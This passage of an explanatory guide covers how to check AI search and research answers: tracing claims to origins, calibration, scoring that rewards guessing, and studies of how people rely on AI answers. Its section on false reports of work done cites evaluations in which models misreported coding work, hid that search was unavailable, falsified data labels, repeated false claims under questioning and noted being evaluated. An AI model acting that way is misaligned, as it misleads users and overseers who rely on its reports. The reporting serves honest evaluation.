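*SealQA* also compared models with people. Five researchers tried 50 of the Seal-Hard questions, with unlimited use of Google and 15 minutes for each question. They averaged 38.8 percent, and the best of them scored 64.0 percent. On the same sample, o3 scored 28.0 percent. GPT-5 later scored 63.8 percent on the full set, close to the best person's score. When the team gave the five people five pages for each question, one right and four misleading or conflicting, they still averaged only 50.4 percent.

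The evidence against AI search comes mainly from Google's AI summaries. Aral and colleagues found that these linked to fewer high-credibility sites and more low-credibility ones than the ordinary results did. They took their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which scores news outlets on factors such as failed fact checks and openness about ownership and sources, and they counted "medium" sites as low. But the service had rated only about a fifth of the sites in either kind of result, so the comparison leaves out the rest, which may well include many of the statistical offices and company pages needed to answer a query with several constraints.

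To compare how varied the text was, Aral and colleagues turned each snippet or sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the distance between all pairs:

variety = average of [1 − cos(*a*, *b*)],

where *a* and *b* are the embeddings of two different pieces and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. Pieces with the same meaning have a distance near 0. The summaries' lower variety held on every topic, even after a program had reworded everything in a similar style. Some difference is to be expected, though, because a summary tries to answer one question while ten snippets come from ten separate pages.

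A reasoning model often opens more pages than a person would, which helps if the pages draw on different evidence. If they all copy the same article, they appear to support one another but add no evidence beyond it.

### A procedure for tracing a claim

1. **Find the first publisher.** Look on the cited page for the origin of the claim, then open that source and repeat until there is nothing further back. For a statistic, this is whoever collected the data. For a quotation, it is a recording, a transcript or the reporter who heard it.
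2. **Count independent origins, not pages.** Two pages count separately only if their publishers got the information in different ways. A news agency's report that appears in 20 newspapers counts once.
3. **Compare dates.** Note when the event happened or what period the figure covers, when the page first appeared and when someone last updated it. A new article may contain an old figure.
4. **Ask for the strongest contrary source.** A request such as "Find the most reliable source that disagrees with this figure, and explain why they differ" works better than "Are you sure?", because it gives the model something to search for. The contrary source needs the same checks. If the model finds none, it may simply have missed it.

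For decisions about health, money, law or voting, Aral and colleagues recommend a "two-click rule", which means opening at least two primary sources behind any AI answer. Primary sources matter here because two copies of the same article provide only one piece of evidence.

### Four pages with one origin

Suppose a model reports that 86 percent of young children in Cyprus were vaccinated against measles in 2021, and cites Knoema, DataHub, Our World in Data and the World Bank. The four pages agree, which looks like strong confirmation.

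| Cited page | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| Knoema | An aggregator, probably copying the World Bank |
| DataHub | The World Bank |
| Our World in Data | The World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF |
| World Bank | WHO and UNICEF |

All four pages lead back to the estimates that WHO and UNICEF publish together, which rely heavily on what each country's government reports. If the Cypriot authorities had miscounted, all four would probably repeat the mistake. An independent check would need different evidence, such as a survey of children's vaccination cards.

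If an original source has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, ten pages that copy it also have a 10 percent chance of all being wrong. Two independent sources, each with the same risk, would both be wrong only 1 percent of the time.

Copies can also differ. WHO and UNICEF revise their estimates for earlier years when they publish new ones, so copies made in 2022 and 2025 may show different figures for 2021. A user who saw both might think two organisations had reached different conclusions, when one copy is just older.

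How much the single origin matters depends on the question. The vaccination question names the World Bank as its source, so copies are a problem only if they are out of date. Someone who wants to know whether children in Cyprus are actually protected needs the second kind of evidence.

Sometimes a reader cannot trace a claim to its original source. In the broadcasters' study, Gemini answered a question about a gesture by Elon Musk with material it attributed to Radio France. The material came from a satirical programme, and the link went to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. Gemini credited a second claim to a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled *Le Monde* article. A reader without a subscription could try a library, look for another outlet with its own reporting, or leave the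 claim out.

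## Reading the model's confidence, refusals and reports of failure

A model's output often includes statements about its own work, such as that it is sure of an answer, found nothing, or checked every figure. Users need to know how far to trust these statements, because reading them takes seconds while tracing a claim can take an hour.

### What calibration means

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers given at 90 percent confidence, about 90 should be right. The number could vary by chance from about 84 to 96, but if only 70 are right, the model is overconfident.

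The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines. Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σᵢ (*n*ᵢ / *n*) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|,

where *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in group *i* and *n* is the total. Here is an invented example with 200 answers.

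| Stated confidence | Answers | Right if calibrated | Actually right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 70 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 60 | 42 | 39 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 22 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is (100 × 0.20 + 60 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.05) / 200 = 0.125, so stated confidence differs from accuracy by 12.5 percentage points on average.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. For example, a model that is right 60 percent of the time and gives every answer 60 percent confidence has an ECE of zero. To help the user decide, the confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

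*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes three forms of confidence: the probabilities a model computes for each piece of text, the confidence it states in words or numbers, and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. A model can be well calibrated in one form and badly in another. Users see only the text, and a stated 90 percent may be unreliable even when the model's internal probabilities are well calibrated.

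### Does searching improve calibration?

Most models are overconfident even without search. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 popular models on various reasoning tasks and found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. They were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Reasoning models gave more finely graded estimates. Questions with several constraints are usually hard, so high stated confidence in an answer to one deserves extra suspicion.

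*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found in a pilot study that web search systematically made agents overconfident, and links this to noise in search results. A model has better grounds for its answer when it has read the right page, but it may also become more confident after reading a page on the right subject that gives a figure for the wrong year.

A long search may make a model more overconfident. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey which observed that stated confidence becomes more inflated as an agent's record of its work grows. In the paper's own tests, agents were prompted for their confidence in three ways, and their stated confidence exceeded their success rate with all three. One suggested reason is that an agent tends to justify an action it has committed to instead of looking for faults in it.

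Search can therefore make a model more accurate but worse calibrated. As an invented example, suppose a model gets 30 of 100 hard questions right without search, with a stated confidence of 50 percent, and 60 right with search, with a stated confidence of 90 percent. It is right twice as often, but the gap between its confidence and its accuracy has grown from 20 points to 30. Users can't work out from the studies how much to subtract from a particular product's "90 percent".

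The gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy can be very large. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) asked a model how likely it was to answer factual questions correctly without looking anything up. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.618, about what a model would get if it always claimed 90 percent confidence and was right 28 percent of the time. The researchers then used questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into a realistic estimate, which reduced the error to 0.029. The model's stated confidence therefore contained useful information, even though it was far off as a probability.

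In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, the agents' confidence scores also helped to rank cases but couldn't serve as probabilities without correction. If a model gives one item on a list 95 percent confidence and another 70 percent, the user should check the 70 percent item first but still check the other.

### Why training can reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess partly because the usual tests reward guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. On most tests, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than "I don't know" does.

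The team looked at ten popular tests. Nine marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its marking scheme "I don't know" might score lower than a passable answer containing invented facts.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and take away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" still earns 0. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

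*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*.

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2 for this threshold, apparently by mistake, since that would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67 percent. With the correct penalty, the expected score is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3.

| Chance of being right | Expected score, usual marking | Expected score, penalty of 3 | Better choice with the penalty |
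|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | "I don't know" |
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | "I don't know" |

The scoring rule can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, the first answers "I don't know" and the second guesses, getting 10 right and 30 wrong. Under the usual rule, where a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, the first model scores 60 and the second scores 70. If each wrong answer instead loses three points, the first still scores 60 but the second scores −20.

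Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer. In BrowseComp, for example, every question has an answer, so "I couldn't find it" never earns a point. Training that rewards only correct final answers also encourages guessing.

Some errors start earlier, when a model first learns from its training text. The model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other facts, so it must have seen it. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to invent at least 20 percent of birthdays at this stage. Later training could teach it to admit that it doesn't know, but tests that reward guessing discourage this.

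### Objections to the scoring argument

The argument rests on proofs and a small survey of tests. It explains why guessing can raise scores, but it doesn't include an experiment showing that different marking would make models more honest.

Tests are only one source of this pressure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that people who rate answers during training often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A model trained on their ratings learns to sound sure, and AI graders can make this worse. Changing how public tests are scored wouldn't change what those raters prefer.

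*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites a more pessimistic argument, a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The proof doesn't rule out honest models. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, although nobody would want to use it.

A threshold also helps only if the model can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right. A model that estimates its chance at 90 percent when it is really 60 percent will answer at a threshold of 75 percent and lose 0.6 points on average. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can follow a stated threshold. Earlier research cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* gives some reason for hope, because it found larger models reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

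Research answers don't fit neatly into the categories right, wrong and "I don't know". For a list of 40 candidates, the most useful answer may be that 31 meet every constraint and the evidence on the other nine is incomplete. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme, which uses these three categories, ignores how serious an error is and counts a report with one false statement as wrong, just like a report with twenty.

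Finally, developers can reduce factual errors even while well-known tests still reward guessing. OpenAI still reports BrowseComp as the share of questions answered correctly, which rewards guessing. Yet OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations where users had flagged mistakes. This doesn't show that Astra guesses less, because it may know more.

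### What "I found nothing" means

When a model says that it found nothing, the thing may not exist, or the search may have missed it. How much the user learns depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose a report is as likely to exist as not, and the search would find an existing report with probability *s*. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that the report exists is

(1 − *s*) / (2 − *s*).

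If there was a 50 percent chance that a matching answer existed before the model searched and found nothing, that chance drops to 17 percent if the search would find an existing answer 80 percent of the time, but only to 38 percent if it would find one 40 percent of the time.

Users therefore need to know what the model tried, and different messages call for different follow-ups.

| Message | Possible reasons | What to ask for |
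|---|---|---|
| "I found no evidence of this" | There is none, or the search missed it | The queries, languages and sites tried |
| "I couldn't open the page" | The site blocks agents, or a tool failed | The address, so that the user can open it |
| "Nothing meets all your conditions" | No candidate qualifies, or a figure is missing | The closest candidates and what each one fails |
| "I can't help with this" | A company rule, not a lack of evidence | Whether any part of the question is allowed |

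An answer of "I don't know" is often worth taking seriously, because much of a model's training discourages it. But it may be based on only the first few searches, so trying again with a named source can still succeed.

### False reports of work done

A user who reads "I checked all twelve figures" may skip the check. It matters a great deal whether the model really did it.

The results table in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which the rate fell from 12.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2 percent for Astra. This benchmark probably measures misleading claims about what the model can do, such as saying that it can open a private database when it can't, rather than false facts in research answers. The announcement also describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" of such claims and says that Astra was three times less likely to misdescribe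 its capabilities. The drop in the table is about the same size (12.2 is 2.9 times 4.2), so the table most likely refers to the same test.

Two tests in the system card are closer to research. In one, OpenAI gave models a task that would normally need a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final answer didn't mention that. The other used coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports about actions, access to tools, checks or work still in progress. The table shows the older model's failure rate as a multiple of the newer model's, with both at maximum reasoning effort.

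| Models compared | Didn't admit that search was unavailable | Misreported coding work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 10 times | 4 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Nearly 16 times | Nearly 8 times |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna | Nearly 3 times | More than 3 times |

The last two rows come from slightly updated versions of the tests, so they don't show that GPT-6 Sol is more honest than Astra. Ratios also don't give the actual rates, since a tenfold fall could be from 50 to 5 percent or from 5 to 0.5 percent. OpenAI ran the tests without the standard instructions that its products include to prevent such deception, so users of those products should see fewer false reports than occurred in the tests.

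OpenAI also estimated how Astra would behave in everyday use by having it continue 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. An AI monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.62 percent of them, compared with 19.46 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI counts overstated confidence and exaggerated success as minor misbehaviour, along with other faults, so the rate of false reports must be lower. Flags for deception and concealed uncertainty were also less common with Astra.

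Apollo Research, an outside group, tested a near-final version of Astra for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. The low rate may not carry over to real work. In about half of the samples across Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning effort, Astra wrote that it was being evaluated, so Apollo warns that these results are weak evidence about Astra's alignment.

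None of this measures how often a model falsely reports opening a page, or drops one of the user's constraints without mentioning it. The closest evidence is the older search agents that treated answers as finished while constraints were unresolved, and the false claims of completion in *BABA-Bench*. Together with OpenAI's results, this evidence suggests that false reports have become rarer but haven't disappeared.

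Many products list the searches a model ran and the pages it opened, and the easiest way to check the model's report of its work is to compare it with that list. If the model says it checked the measles figures on the World Bank's site, that page should be listed. If it's missing, there is good reason to doubt the report, though a listed page doesn't prove that the model read the right row. The list is better evidence than the model's description of its own reasoning, especially since OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

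### What developers say models should do

Written standards at both OpenAI and Anthropic would rule out such reports. OpenAI's standard is the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company revised the Spec in October 2026 because more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

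One of the five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means the model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. When a query has several constraints, the model should therefore say which ones it couldn't confirm, and shouldn't report a check it didn't run.

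Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. Under the Spec, models should seek clarification where needed and make their actions easy for people to follow. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they offer little guidance on difficult cases. A partial result can be a difficult case. If a model has confirmed 31 of 40 items, for example, it may be unclear whether it should stop and say so or keep searching.

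Anthropic's counterpart is its constitution for Claude, which, as Mowshowitz notes, relies more on character and virtue than on rules. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the kinds of honesty the company looks for when it assesses whether Claude follows the constitution. They include expressing appropriate uncertainty, not guessing when confidence is low, and not creating false impressions through framing or omission. By that standard, a model that ignores one of the user's conditions without saying so is being dishonest, even if every figure in its list is correct. The summary says that Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty, but this again compares models without giving a rate.

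OpenAI says its current models don't fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow an earlier version of the Spec. The Spec also covers things like style and sensitive topics, so an overall score on those tests wouldn't show how often a model is honest.

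### Requests that expose doubt

Users can ask for the information that these standards call for. Four requests are particularly useful for multi-constraint queries:

- "Which of my conditions has the weakest evidence, and what exactly did you find for it?"
- "How sure are you that the source says this, and how sure are you that it answers my question?"
- "List every page you couldn't open and every condition you couldn't check."
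- "Answer only if you are more than 75 percent sure. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and 'I don't know' earns 0."

There is little direct evidence on how well these requests work. Asking the model to name the weakest condition has the best indirect support, because it uses the model's confidence only to rank the conditions, and the user can then check the weakest one first. If the model names an easy condition, such as population, when the real weak point is a measles figure with no date, the user loses only a minute.

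Asking a model separately how confident it is in the source and in the answer can reveal a difference between the two. In the vaccination question, a model could be almost certain that a page gives 86 percent for Cyprus and much less certain that the figure is for 2023. *DualStake* (2026) describes a way to train deep research agents to state these two kinds of confidence separately. A model without such training may give high numbers for both.

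A list of the pages the model didn't open and the conditions it didn't check is useful because the user can compare it with the record of the search. But the model may leave something out, and questioning it isn't a reliable way to find the omission. Astra sometimes repeated false claims when Apollo questioned it.

Kalai and colleagues proposed the threshold for tests, not as advice to users. In their paper, they describe asking DeepSeek-V3 in 2025 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Newer models may follow such an instruction better, but an answer given under a 75 percent threshold still needs checking.

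Making any of these requests in a new conversation may help, since an agent that has already chosen an answer tends to defend it. The user can paste in the conditions and the proposed answer, without the original reasoning, and ask the model to look for a condition the answer doesn't meet.

Someone who asks many similar questions can also measure a model's calibration by recording its stated confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right. If 21 of 30 answers given at "90 percent" were right, the user should treat "90 percent" as about 70 percent. With only 30 answers, the true figure could be from about 50 to 85 percent. The record is also of little use once the company replaces the model.

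## How far people rely on AI answers, and how often they check them

A model's mistake does harm only if someone acts on it. How often that happens depends on how much people use AI answers and how well they check them. *Overreliance* means accepting a wrong AI answer when a check would have shown the error. *Underreliance* means rejecting a correct AI answer.

### What people say they use

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults about AI in February 2026. About four in ten use chatbots to search for information, and six in ten read the AI summaries above search results (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In the same survey, 24 percent said they use a chatbot every day, 25 percent use one less often and 51 percent don't use them (Pew Research Center, *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*).

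*Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) compares the 49 percent who use chatbots with 33 percent in 2024. The comparison is inexact because Pew has changed the question since 2024, when it asked whether people had ever used a chatbot. The earlier question would count people who tried one once and gave up, so regular use may have grown by more than 16 points.

AI summaries reach more people than chatbots do. Pew surveyed 5,166 adults in August 2026, and 77 percent said they came across summaries at least sometimes. Eddy reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (2026) that 59 percent saw them often or extremely often, up from 45 percent in 2025. Eddy notes that the summaries may have become more common, or people may have become better at noticing them. Google was already showing more of them by 2025. When Aral and colleagues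 ran the same queries in the United States in 2024 and 2025, the share that returned a summary rose from 42 to 67 percent.

Most Americans still use search engines rather than chatbots for news. Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that 15 percent of people in the August survey got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9 percent a year earlier, while 65 percent never did. Only 1 percent preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news. In *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (2026), Reed found that seven in ten adults got news from search engines, many of them because they wanted more detail on a story or confirmation of it. People who have replaced search engines with chatbots for news therefore number at most about a fifth of those who still use search. Chatbot use was also low for election information, with 8 percent of adults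 having asked chatbots about the 2026 elections, according to Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026).

Among people who ever get news from chatbots, 57 percent told Pew that they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes. That is about one in five adults. The figure doesn't measure how often chatbots are wrong, because people can report only the errors they notice, and some may have counted true stories they didn't believe.

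Readers can learn little from these surveys about questions with several constraints, because the category "searching for information" includes both asking a chatbot for the population of Mauritius and asking it for the vaccination list.

### What browsing records show

People don't always remember or admit what they do online, so recorded behaviour is a useful check on surveys. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, used records of the web addresses US households opened on desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. They counted *referrals*, visits to outside websites that the browser traces to ChatGPT or a search engine.

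| | Google | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one use | A search query | A session |
| Number of uses | 61.7 million | 409,133 |
| Uses with at least one referral | 31.1% | 5.4% |
| Households with no referral in ten months | 9.6% | 74.4% |

The two kinds of use are not equivalent. A ChatGPT session can contain many questions, so the share of individual questions that led to a website was probably lower than 5.4 percent. But many sessions, such as those spent drafting a letter, don't call for a website. The gap was still 29 percentage points when comparing the same household in the same week.

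The last row is less striking than it looks, because households that used ChatGPT averaged only seven sessions each over the ten months. If every session had a 5.4 percent chance of producing a referral, 68 percent of households with seven sessions would have no referrals (0.946⁷).

People who left ChatGPT for other sites seem to have visited many of them. If all the recorded referrals came from the sessions counted here, sessions with any referrals averaged almost eight, compared with fewer than two for a Google query. A few users may therefore have followed up thoroughly while most didn't follow up at all.

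Shi and colleagues could see which other websites a household visited within 15 minutes of a session, but not what people asked. Referrals were most common in sessions close to visits to technical sites for developers (13.6 percent had one) and academic research sites (12.9 percent). These sessions are probably the most likely to involve research questions with several conditions, yet about seven out of eight had no referral.

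### Instead of search, or as well as search?

OpenAI said in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, counting only requests that trigger a web search. As Shi and colleagues note, the report of this claim doesn't give the source of the Google figure. Even if the ratio is right, people who search with ChatGPT may still use Google too.

Shi and colleagues studied whether ChatGPT replaced ordinary searches by following 1,008 households that began using it regularly, defined as at least three weeks in a row. They counted searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo, and compared these households with others that would start later. The 1,008 households averaged about 35 searches a week before they adopted ChatGPT.

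| Time since regular use began | Change in weekly searches |
|---|---|
| Weeks 0–3 | +8.8 |
| Weeks 4–19 | −5.7 |
| Weeks 20–30 | −13.8 |

At first, people used ChatGPT as well as search, and searched about a quarter more than before. By the last period, they were searching 39 percent less. ChatGPT may not have caused either change. Someone starting a job hunt or a new project might begin using ChatGPT and search more at the same time, then search less once that was over.

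A second comparison avoids part of this problem because it uses a date OpenAI chose: 5 February 2025, when ChatGPT's web search became available to people without an account. Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that had already used ChatGPT without signing in with 429 that had used Google's Gemini but not ChatGPT. The ChatGPT households had more sessions afterwards, but the estimated average change in their ordinary searches was zero, with a margin of error of nearly four searches a week in either direction.

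Households that had searched less than the typical household cut their ordinary searches by 3.7 a week, or 36 percent, while those that had searched more showed no clear change. Shi and colleagues suggest that the two groups search for different things. An AI answer can replace a visit to a maths tool or a phone maker's product page, but someone who wants to watch a particular video still has to go to the site that hosts it.

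One reason to be cautious about the 36 percent is that the light searchers gained only 0.11 ChatGPT sessions a week, or roughly one every nine weeks. If those extra sessions alone had replaced the missing searches, each would have replaced 34 of them. Sessions that would have happened anyway could also have replaced more searches once ChatGPT could look things up. Even so, the ratio is high enough to suggest that some of the decline had another cause.

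These records all end in July 2025 or earlier and exclude phones. They also can't show whether the searches that disappeared were for single facts or were part of a longer research task with several constraints.

### How often people click on a cited source

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18 percent of the panel's Google searches produced an AI summary. This is far below the shares Aral and colleagues measured, probably because many of the panel's searches were of kinds that rarely trigger one, such as typing a website's name to reach it.

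| Next step after the results page | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked on an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The differences in the last two rows remained after the team accounted for each person's habits and the query's length and wording. The study still can't show that the summaries caused these differences, because Google may show summaries for questions that can be answered in one sentence.

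The measurements have other weaknesses. The panel searched in March, but the team collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, so some people may have seen a different summary or none. The team counted only the first three cited links. It also treated a session as over if the person left the browser for just five seconds.

Longer queries are the closest match in this study to questions with several constraints. For these queries, the gap in clicks on ordinary results between pages with and without a summary was a little smaller. For every ten extra words, the odds of clicking an ordinary result on a page with a summary rose by about a fifth relative to the odds on a page without one. People with more complicated questions may be somewhat less willing to stop at the summary, though a long query doesn't necessarily contain several conditions.

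### Why a missing click doesn't prove overreliance

It is tempting to conclude from the 1 percent figure that 99 percent of people trust AI summaries blindly. But overreliance requires a wrong answer, an error that a check would expose, and a user who accepts the answer. Its frequency is therefore

*w* × *c* × *u*,

where *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that a check would expose, and *u* is the share of those exposable errors that the user accepts. Suppose that one summary in ten is wrong and that opening the cited page would expose six in ten of the errors. If nobody ever checked and everybody believed the summary, overreliance would occur in 6 percent of cases, not 99 percent. For questions with several constraints, *w* is likely to be higher, so skipping the check is riskier.

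Users who don't click a link in the AI answer may also have known enough to judge it, given up on the question, or not cared whether the answer was right. Skipping a check can be sensible when a mistake would do little harm, as the break-even calculation for checking time showed. Users may also have checked another way, by clicking on an ordinary result, running a second search or asking someone.

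Counting clicks on a chatbot's citations can miss much of the checking people do. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. 68 percent of participants opened at least one non-AI web page. Participants opened an average of 1.7 such pages per question, or about 2,000 in total, but only 1 percent of these, about 20 pages, came from links the chatbot had provided.

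The setting probably encouraged people to check answers with a fresh search, because each question had a "Web Search" button that opened Google results for that question. Using it took no more effort than following a citation. A fresh search is still a reasonable way to check, since a cited page may be the source of the model's mistake and a new search can turn up a page that disagrees.

### Who checks, and when

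Yazan and colleagues had the chatbot give each person three right and three wrong answers. Several of the questions had more than one condition, and the wrong answers met some but not all of them. One question asked which global investment firm had committed to a $5 billion fund for India in 2025. The right answer was that none had, but the chatbot could name BlackRock. Another asked which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was a type of mosquito, which is neither a single animal nor a man-eater.

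Most of the 199 participants opened ordinary web pages either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63); the other 54 did so for some. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no detectable difference to whether people opened such a page. People who trusted chatbots in general were less likely to consult other sources. Those who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were more likely to open ordinary pages.

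Participants' written accounts of their checking don't match their behaviour well. When Yazan and colleagues asked them afterwards how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong, and only 33 said they always checked. Yet nearly three-quarters of the participants had opened ordinary pages either every time or never.

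The experiment can't show how often people check in daily life. Participants knew the extension was recording them, earned a small bonus for right answers and had a search button on every page, all of which would encourage checking. Many people dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension. One of the six questions asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. Sources disagree about whether Estonia did so in 2000 or France in 2009, so someone who accepted the chatbot's "2000" may have had good reason to.

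It is better to decide what to check before reading the answer, because a user who waits for something to sound wrong may never check at all. A user who has already decided to confirm the measles figures will do so even if the answer sounds convincing.

### Checking doesn't always help

Opening more ordinary web pages did not make participants in Yazan and colleagues' study more accurate. They had seen the chatbot's answer first, and many said they looked for agreement between sources. Yazan and colleagues think participants therefore stopped as soon as they found one page that agreed with the chatbot's answer. Such a page is easy to find for a question with several constraints. For example, a search for BlackRock and India would bring up real investments that differ from the one in the question only in date or amount.

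Yazan and colleagues cite other experiments with similar results. In one, people who looked up false or misleading news stories became 18 to 22 percent more likely to rate them as true. In another, people answered medical questions with AI help and could also search the web. Those who searched agreed less blindly with the AI and were more accurate, but the group with AI still did worse than people who had no AI.

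Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate than those who didn't. This is weak evidence that asking a second model improves accuracy, because each participant was no more accurate on the questions where they consulted other AI tools more. People who use several AI tools may just be better at this kind of task.

### How citations affect trust

Citations can make an answer look as if someone has already checked it, even though they are meant to help readers check it themselves. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this with 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. Participants read answers to nine queries on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccine schedules, and rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was.

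Li and Aral showed some participants answers with links to references and others answers without them. They also varied whether the links were valid or were broken, wrong or invented. People trusted answers more and were more willing to share them when the answers had links, whether or not the links were valid. The increase was larger among people without a college degree and those who had never worked in technology.

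The links led people to click more and spend longer on the answer. But trust did not fall when the links were bad, presumably because many people rated the answer without opening them or didn't lower their rating when a link was broken. The effect was significant for questions about inflation policy, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for the other six subjects.

Li and Aral measured people's opinions rather than their decisions, and someone who rates an answer as trustworthy may still check it before acting on it. The answers came from Google's AI summaries, which are much shorter than a research report. The experiment therefore can't show whether a report with a hundred links would look even more thorough or put readers off with its length.

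The study also showed participants identical information labelled as either AI or ordinary search results. On average, they trusted it less when they believed that AI had written it, and they also clicked more and spent longer on it. The AI label is therefore unlikely to explain why Chapekis and colleagues recorded fewer clicks on pages with AI summaries. A more plausible reason is that those pages have a ready-made answer at the top. The difference in trust is one of the study's less certain results, because its statistical significance changed in one of the extra tests.

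### Too much trust and too little

Trust helps when a model is right and hurts when it is wrong, as the next table shows for the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. Each number is the factor by which the odds of a correct answer changed for a person one standard deviation above average. For example, multiplying the odds by 1.7 turns a 60 percent chance into 72 percent. An asterisk marks results that could easily be due to chance.

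| Above-average level of | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Familiarity with the topic | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Knowledge of AI terms | 0.9* | 1.5 |

Most of these traits made people more or less likely to accept the chatbot's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Only knowledge of AI terms, such as "hallucination" and "token", helped people reject wrong answers without clearly making them less likely to accept right ones. Feeling familiar with the topic made people more likely to accept a wrong answer, perhaps because the wrong answers were common misconceptions.

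The second row calls for caution because participants rated a question's difficulty after answering it. Someone who had already found an answer different from the chatbot's might have concluded that the question was hard for the chatbot. In that case, the rating would be partly a result of the disagreement rather than a cause of it.

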